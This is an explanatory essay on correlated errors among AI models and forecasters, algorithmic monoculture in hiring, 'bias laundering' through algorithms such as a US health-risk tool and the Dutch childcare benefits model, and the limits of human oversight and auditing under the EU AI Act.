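Voting shows how less accurate members can make a group more accurate. Suppose three language models each choose correctly between two diagnoses in 85% of cases, but always make the same mistakes. Their majority vote is also right 85% of the time. Three physicians who are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, reach 84% by voting. A group of one model and two of those physicians reaches 88% if the model's errors are also independent of theirs.

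### Different models with the same mistakes

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

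Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong answer seems more plausible than the others, which could mislead people too. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An institution that buys advice from several leading developers may therefore get less independent advice than it expects.

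Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the correlation directly for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. With three equally accurate forecasters, the formula implies that averaging would reduce the error variance by only 15%. Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would reduce it by 53%. (Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.)

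The contrast with people is probably too strong, because yes-or-no questions produce correlated errors even among forecasters who share no misconceptions. If two forecasters put every event at about 50%, both will be about 50 points too low when the event happens and 50 points too high when it doesn't, so their errors will be almost perfectly correlated. A fairer comparison would use the correlation between individual people on the same 568 questions.

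Spiro also looked for signs that language models had influenced the Metaculus crowd. For 179 questions, the study compared the last crowd forecast before November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, with the first after 1 February 2023. After allowing for movement towards the true outcome, the crowd had moved about 2% of the way towards the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −3% to 7%). This doesn't show that the crowd is safe from shared errors, because few forecasters may have relied on a chatbot so soon, and the models in the study were newer than any they could have used.

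### How AI forecasters compare with experts in late 2026

The case for giving an AI's advice a large weight has strengthened as AI forecasts have improved. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

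The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that they also worked largely alone, although superforecasters usually do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result, but both objections are fair.

It also reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. If newer systems also rely heavily on market prices, a team that averages an AI's forecast with the market's may be counting the same information twice.

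Metaculus avoids using an old human baseline by running new contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. The table gives the average score of a team of leading AI systems against a team of professionals, where zero is a tie.

| Contest | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 could easily be chance (p = 0.94), as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system. In a separate Metaculus contest that summer, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

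These contests also show that adding more machines helped only up to a point. The summer's team of ten systems scored −0.3, but a team of all 274 scored −12.1. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that the best system scored −4.5 alone, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate. Here, each larger team included weaker systems, and their errors were probably too similar for averaging to offset the lower accuracy.

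An expert can still be worth including when an AI is equally accurate. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by about 13%. Metaculus could test this by also scoring a combined team of professionals and AI systems.

### Many employers with one screening vendor

Correlated errors matter even when decisions aren't averaged, as when several employers use the same screening software, because an applicant usually needs only one employer to say yes. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 30% of good applicants, independently of one another. All five reject only about 1 good applicant in 400. If they all switch to one vendor's model that wrongly rejects 15%, each employer makes half as many of these errors, but all five now reject the same 15% of good applicants.

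*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied real recommendations from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants using online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the employer's current staff in a role from other players, then uses it to recommend applicants.

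The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because most positions attract too many applications for people to read them all. The data don't show whom the employers hired.

### Gaps that disappear in the total

US guidelines flag possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test.

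Testing each position separately gave a different result. About 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5% of positions failed, and those positions received 15% of applications from Asian applicants. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have advanced. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect the true numbers to be higher.

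Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains how a total can hide such gaps. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. The model for a warehouse job recommends 66 Black and 56 white applicants, while the model for a finance job recommends 40 and 56. The finance job fails the test, with a ratio of 0.71, but the two jobs together have a ratio of 0.95. The warehouse model's recommendations don't help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

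The pymetrics games don't ask about race, and the company tries to remove bias from each model. An employer could still end up with a biased model, so auditing the vendor's overall results is not enough.

### Applicants rejected everywhere

The models rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied to ten from all ten. If each position had independently rejected half its applicants, a higher rate than the actual average, these figures would have been about 6% and 0.1%. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate in a more careful comparison, and also found that significantly more people were rejected from every position they applied to than independent decisions would produce.

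This doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections. Competent employers working separately would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. The researchers therefore examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants rejected everywhere in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

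But the earlier researchers designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for every firm to reject. The match is therefore weak evidence of how separate employers would treat real people. Following the same real applicants as they applied to employers that use different vendors would be a better test.

The shared system may also add errors of its own, because applicants can play the games only once every 330 days and pymetrics reuses the results. If someone plays badly because of a headache, that result counts in every application they make for most of a year. Letting a random sample of applicants play again after a week would show how many rejections depend on a bad day.

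Few people seem to be unacceptable to every model. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers simulated applications to a realistic range of positions, applicants had to submit 25 applications to have less than a 0.1% chance of being rejected everywhere, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

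### Language models as screeners

Employers who replace such vendors with language models from different companies may not get independent decisions either. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models from different developers choose between pairs of invented candidates. They tested each model before and after post-training, when developers adjust a model to give more useful answers.

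Post-training made the models better at choosing candidates by their skills and experience, but it also made their choices more alike. The share of candidates that every model excluded rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. Age was the main reason for the differences between groups, because post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates. Some of the extra agreement is presumably justified, since better models should agree more often about weak candidates, but a shared bias against older people is harder to defend.

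Kim and colleagues simulated how such agreement might affect a whole job market. Each of 20 firms was randomly assigned a language model and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen independently at random.

Their next simulation limited each firm to one hire and each applicant to one job, and here sharing a model had some advantages. When every firm used the same model, the people who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the top-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. The number of jobs was fixed, so exclusion did not leave more people unemployed. But the firms were worse at hiring the best applicants than when they used different models.

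The number of applications a person sent also mattered less when firms shared a model. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one. When all the firms used the same model, that person was only about twice as likely. This is fairer to people who have little time to apply, but it also means that applying to more firms does less to help someone the model has wrongly ranked low.

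## Bias laundering: when advice makes a biased decision look neutral

Bias laundering occurs when a biased judgement or measurement enters a model, the output reproduces the bias, and people treat that output as more neutral, or challenge it less, than they would the same judgement from a person. For example, an applicant whom a model wrongly ranks low may struggle to challenge the result because a score can look more objective than a manager's opinion.

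Suppose a manager gives women lower appraisals than equally good men, and the firm trains a promotion model on those appraisals. If the model rates women lower, the first two conditions hold. But if the promotion panel questions the model's ratings as closely as it would the manager's, the model has only transmitted the bias, as the biased advisers did in the hiring experiments. Laundering occurs if the panel would have asked the manager to justify a low rating but accepts the same rating from the model.

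The third condition matters because challenges correct some biased decisions. Suppose a firm wrongly refuses to promote 100 women, 20 of them appeal, and half of the appeals succeed, so 90 wrong decisions stand. If the refusals come from a model and only 10 women appeal as a result, 95 stand. The model could still be an improvement if it made fewer biased decisions. If it wrongly refused 60 women and 10% of them appealed, with half succeeding as before, 57 wrong decisions would stand.

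### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs who should get extra help. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

The algorithm was biased because it predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,500 a year to a white patient's costs but only $2,000 to a Black patient's, and the programme accepts anyone whose predicted cost is above $9,000. A white patient then needs four conditions to qualify and a Black patient needs five, even if the algorithm predicts every patient's costs perfectly.

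*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This algorithm clearly meets the first two conditions. The bias entered when the designers treated cost as a measure of need, so nobody had to be prejudiced or record a false number. Hiding patients' race from the algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, since costs differ by race. A developer who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs might have found nothing wrong.

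The study did not test the third condition. Health systems evidently found the scores acceptable, but they might have been just as comfortable with a committee of doctors who ranked patients by past spending. To show laundering, researchers need to compare reactions to the same biased decision from a person and from an algorithm.

### Outrage at people and at algorithms

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) made that comparison and found that people were less likely to see a racial or gender disparity as biased when it came from an algorithm. Their explanation is that people expect an algorithm to ignore who someone is and apply the same rules to everybody. The health algorithm did apply one rule to everybody, but that rule produced the bias. Members of stigmatized groups were also less likely to see bias when the disparity came from an algorithm. According to Bonezzi and Ostinelli, this tendency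 also makes people more likely to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against possible discrimination.

The most detailed evidence comes from eight experiments by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because its first screening stage rated women lower. The screener was a human resources specialist for some participants and an algorithm for others. The table gives participants' average ratings from three of the experiments, on scales from 0 to 100.

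| What participants rated | Human screener | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| How prejudiced the screener was | 75 | 59 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 73 | 61 |
| Outrage at the company, before learning of the discrimination | 11 | 24 |
| Outrage at the company, afterwards | 60 | 65 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 67 | 49 |

Participants were less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination than by a human's because, according to a statistical analysis, they saw the algorithm as less prejudiced. The same pattern appeared in five more experiments on race, age and gender. In the largest, with a roughly representative sample of 1,503 people in Britain, outrage was 0.26 standard deviations lower for the algorithm. At that size, a random person who read about the algorithm would be less outraged than a random person who read about the human about 57% of the time, compared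 with 50% if there were no effect.

In two of the eight main experiments, the difference in outrage was not significant at first, so the researchers recruited more participants. Testing twice raises the risk of a false positive, but both results remained significant after correcting for this.

The company itself did not clearly escape blame. Participants disliked its use of an algorithm before they knew about any discrimination, so although their outrage rose less when they learned of it (41 points, against 49 for the company with a human screener), it ended at about the same level. The final level matters more than the rise to an employer deciding whether it could avoid blame by using an algorithm. A different experiment found milder criticism of the company that used an algorithm (54 against 60), but each participant rated both kinds of company side by side, which may have drawn attention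 to the difference.

Lower outrage also doesn't necessarily mean that people are less likely to contest a decision. Bigman and colleagues asked 155 Norwegian technology workers to imagine discrimination at their own firm. The workers were slightly less outraged when an algorithm was responsible, but not significantly less likely to want an apology, an internal audit or an effort to hire more women. The difference in outrage was larger among those who said they knew more about AI, so a lack of technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain it.

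The result on legal liability is hard to interpret because participants were asked whether the company had discriminated intentionally, and they may have been right to see less intent behind an algorithm's ratings. US employment law also covers some practices that have discriminatory effects without intent, so a useful follow-up would measure judgments of liability under that standard.

Who built the algorithm made a bigger difference. When its programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, participants were about as outraged as they were at a human screener (5.8 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). When the programmers' company was founded by women and paid men and women equally, outrage fell to 5.0, although the discrimination was identical. An employer might therefore get more protection from a vendor's good reputation than from using software.

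### Mixed results elsewhere

Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether people see algorithms as less biased. In four experiments with 1,252 people, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found that participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. This is a conference abstract with little detail, but one of its three authors also led the outrage experiments, so a difference between rival research groups can't explain the conflicting results. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) compared risk assessments that were equally accurate and biased, and found that people judged them less fair when they came from an algorithm, especially after biased errors.

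*Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, found no overall difference in how biased the decision seemed. The result influenced participants more, and they thought a decision was less biased if it turned out well. That could be a problem in bail or child protection, where the harm from an unnecessary intervention is often invisible, so the decision may look like a success.

Results about blame differ too. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed officials less for errors when an AI had made the decision or assisted with it. But Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, found that 2,483 people in the Netherlands held public bodies just as responsible for algorithmic discrimination as for human discrimination. Both results could be correct, because the Chinese survey concerned errors in general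 and the Dutch had recently lived through a scandal over algorithmic discrimination.

The Dutch participants did assign less responsibility to a public body when an outside company had developed the algorithm. Together with the finding about programmers, this suggests that outsourcing may weaken accountability more than automation does, even though agencies choose which tools to buy and whether to keep using biased ones.

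People may also redirect blame instead of withdrawing it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), when an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, participants blamed its developer and user more but did not blame the system itself more. This is probably better for someone trying to get a decision changed, because a developer or an employer, unlike a program, can be held accountable.

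Explaining how algorithms become biased may not make people more critical. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) found that telling people that hiring algorithms learn from past human decisions changed their views little. More specific information may work better, at least for the people affected. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) found that women, racial minorities and older people reacted more negatively to a company when its algorithm seemed to sort people into social groups as humans do, for example by using postcodes as a proxy. However, they could react this way only because the researchers had told them how the algorithm worked.

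These experiments all concern people who judge a decision from outside or are harmed by it, but advice might also change the person who makes the decision. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) suggests that a seemingly objective recommendation could make officials feel free to act on their prejudices. If so, advice that fits a stereotype should have more influence when it comes from an algorithm than from a human expert, but in the paper's second experiment it did not. Official advice can still make a biased decision easier to defend, as it may have done for Kentucky's judges, but this need not depend on the advice coming from a machine.

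### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to help choose which of parents' applications for childcare benefits officials should check. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that the model used nationality as a predictive feature and that the decisions that followed discriminated against minority groups. Amnesty International later reported that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no explanation of the scores. An official therefore couldn't easily tell whether a parent's nationality was the reason for the check.

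Policy determined what happened after a check. Under the authority's all-or-nothing rule, parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the entire benefit. Officials often treated paperwork mistakes as fraud. A special fraud team also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and it did not need a risk score for each family to do so.

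The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had low incomes or a migrant background. Many fell into serious debt, and some lost their homes.

Official inquiries held institutions, not the software, responsible. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a €2.75 million fine. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised the tax authority and ministers. It also criticised parliament for passing such an inflexible law and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application. The government resigned the following month.

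The model's biased selection and the policy of demanding full repayment each made the other more harmful. Suppose the authority checks 6% of foreign parents and 3% of Dutch parents, and every parent it checks has received €10,000 but can't document €500 of costs. If parents must repay everything, the average loss is €600 per foreign family and €300 per Dutch family. If they repay only the €500, the averages are €30 and €15. Foreign families lose twice as much in both cases, but the full repayment rule widens the gap from €15 to €300. Choosing families at random would have removed the discrimination in selection, but full repayment would still have ruined many of the families chosen.

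The scandal fits the first two conditions of bias laundering, because a suspicion about foreigners entered the model and influenced who was checked. The third is less certain, because the tax authority's staff also targeted groups of parents without the model for years, which suggests that people were slow to challenge human suspicion too. Secrecy may have protected the model more than any reputation for neutrality did, since parents couldn't contest a score they hadn't been told about.

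### Human oversight as a remedy

The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight to limit such harms. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

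These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force have postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those uses include hiring and decisions about public benefits. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists Article 14 among the duties that the original proposal would delay.

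In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. According to Green, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, because they accept bad advice and override good advice. Green argues that the promise of oversight then makes flawed tools seem acceptable, so agencies can adopt them without fixing them, and frontline staff take the blame when something goes wrong. Green would instead make agencies show in advance that a tool is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

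There is good evidence for the first step. The European professionals were no less likely to follow discriminatory hiring and lending advice than fair advice. But the child-protection workers in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap that their tool would have produced alone, so people do not always fail to correct bias. Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and in several experiments people still made many of the same errors after a warning.

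The second step has been tested less directly. Tao and colleagues found that officials receive less blame for AI-assisted errors, which is consistent with it, but they compared AI with no AI. Researchers could test it more directly by describing the same flawed tool to all participants, telling a random half that an official reviews each case, and asking everyone whether the government should use it. If the promise of review raised support even when people also learned that reviewers rarely caught errors, Green's concern would look well founded.

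Defenders of oversight can reply that it has purposes beyond catching errors in routine cases. Someone who loses a benefit needs a responsible person who can hear new facts, give reasons and change the decision. EU data protection law already gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the result in many cases where a computer alone makes an important decision about them.

Reviewing decisions on appeal is also easier than checking every decision. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. If half of the people wrongly treated appeal, along with 5% of the others, the reviewer sees about 73 cases, of which 25 are wrong. That is about one in three, compared with one in 20 among all decisions, so the reviewer has more reason to look closely at each case and more time to do it. The person who appeals can also point out what the model missed.

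Bias laundering would weaken this safeguard if the model's apparent neutrality discouraged people from appealing. If only a fifth of those wrongly treated appealed, the reviewer would see 10 of the 50 errors instead of 25. Even a sympathetic reviewer can do little if the law leaves no room for a different decision. In the Dutch case, parents could appeal, but for years the courts upheld the rule that made them repay everything.

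The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Green's criticism applies most strongly to an official who must approve hundreds of recommendations a day, while the reply applies most strongly to an independent reviewer with time and authority. An agency could test its routine oversight by mixing closed cases with known errors into the reviewers' workload and counting how many they catch.

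### Auditing a model and auditing a mind

Some also argue that algorithms should make discrimination easier to expose. A prejudiced official can give a plausible reason for each decision and may sincerely believe it. With a model, an auditor can examine what it was built to predict, which data it was trained on, and how its output changes when one detail in a file changes.

An auditor can also gather more evidence about a model than about an official. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between approval rates of 60% and 50%, the auditor needs about 385 cases from each group. An official who decides 100 cases from each group a year would take almost four years to produce them, and the groups' cases might differ in other ways. The auditor could run a model on the same 770 files in an afternoon, then change each applicant's sex and run it again.

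The health algorithm gave each patient a score, so Obermeyer and colleagues could compare Black and white patients with identical scores and identify what to fix. If thousands of doctors had each chosen patients informally, the same bias would have been much harder to find, and there would have been no single design choice to correct. Recorded advice can expose human bias too. Without Kentucky's records of defendants' risk levels, researchers could not have shown that judges there treated Black and white defendants with the same risk level differently.

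A model can help people notice their own bias. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), participants saw more bias in their own earlier decisions when these were presented as an algorithm's than when they knew the decisions were theirs, and they were more likely to correct them. This is consistent with the outrage experiments, because people may be more critical of an algorithm than of themselves but less critical of it than of a stranger. An employer could use this effect by training a simple model on a recruiter's past choices and showing the recruiter the pattern, without using the model to choose candidates.

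But a model that can be audited may never be. Outsiders need access to the scores and to a fair measure of the outcome, which vendors and agencies may refuse to provide. Auditors often also need data on race or health. Orrick reports that the recent amendments to the AI Act extend the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias, which makes this easier.

An audit can also contribute to bias laundering if it tests the wrong thing. A certificate that the health algorithm predicted costs accurately for every race could have been true and still have made a biased way of allocating care look more neutral. An auditor has to ask whether the model predicts what the institution should care about, which requires a judgement about medicine or justice as well as access to the code.
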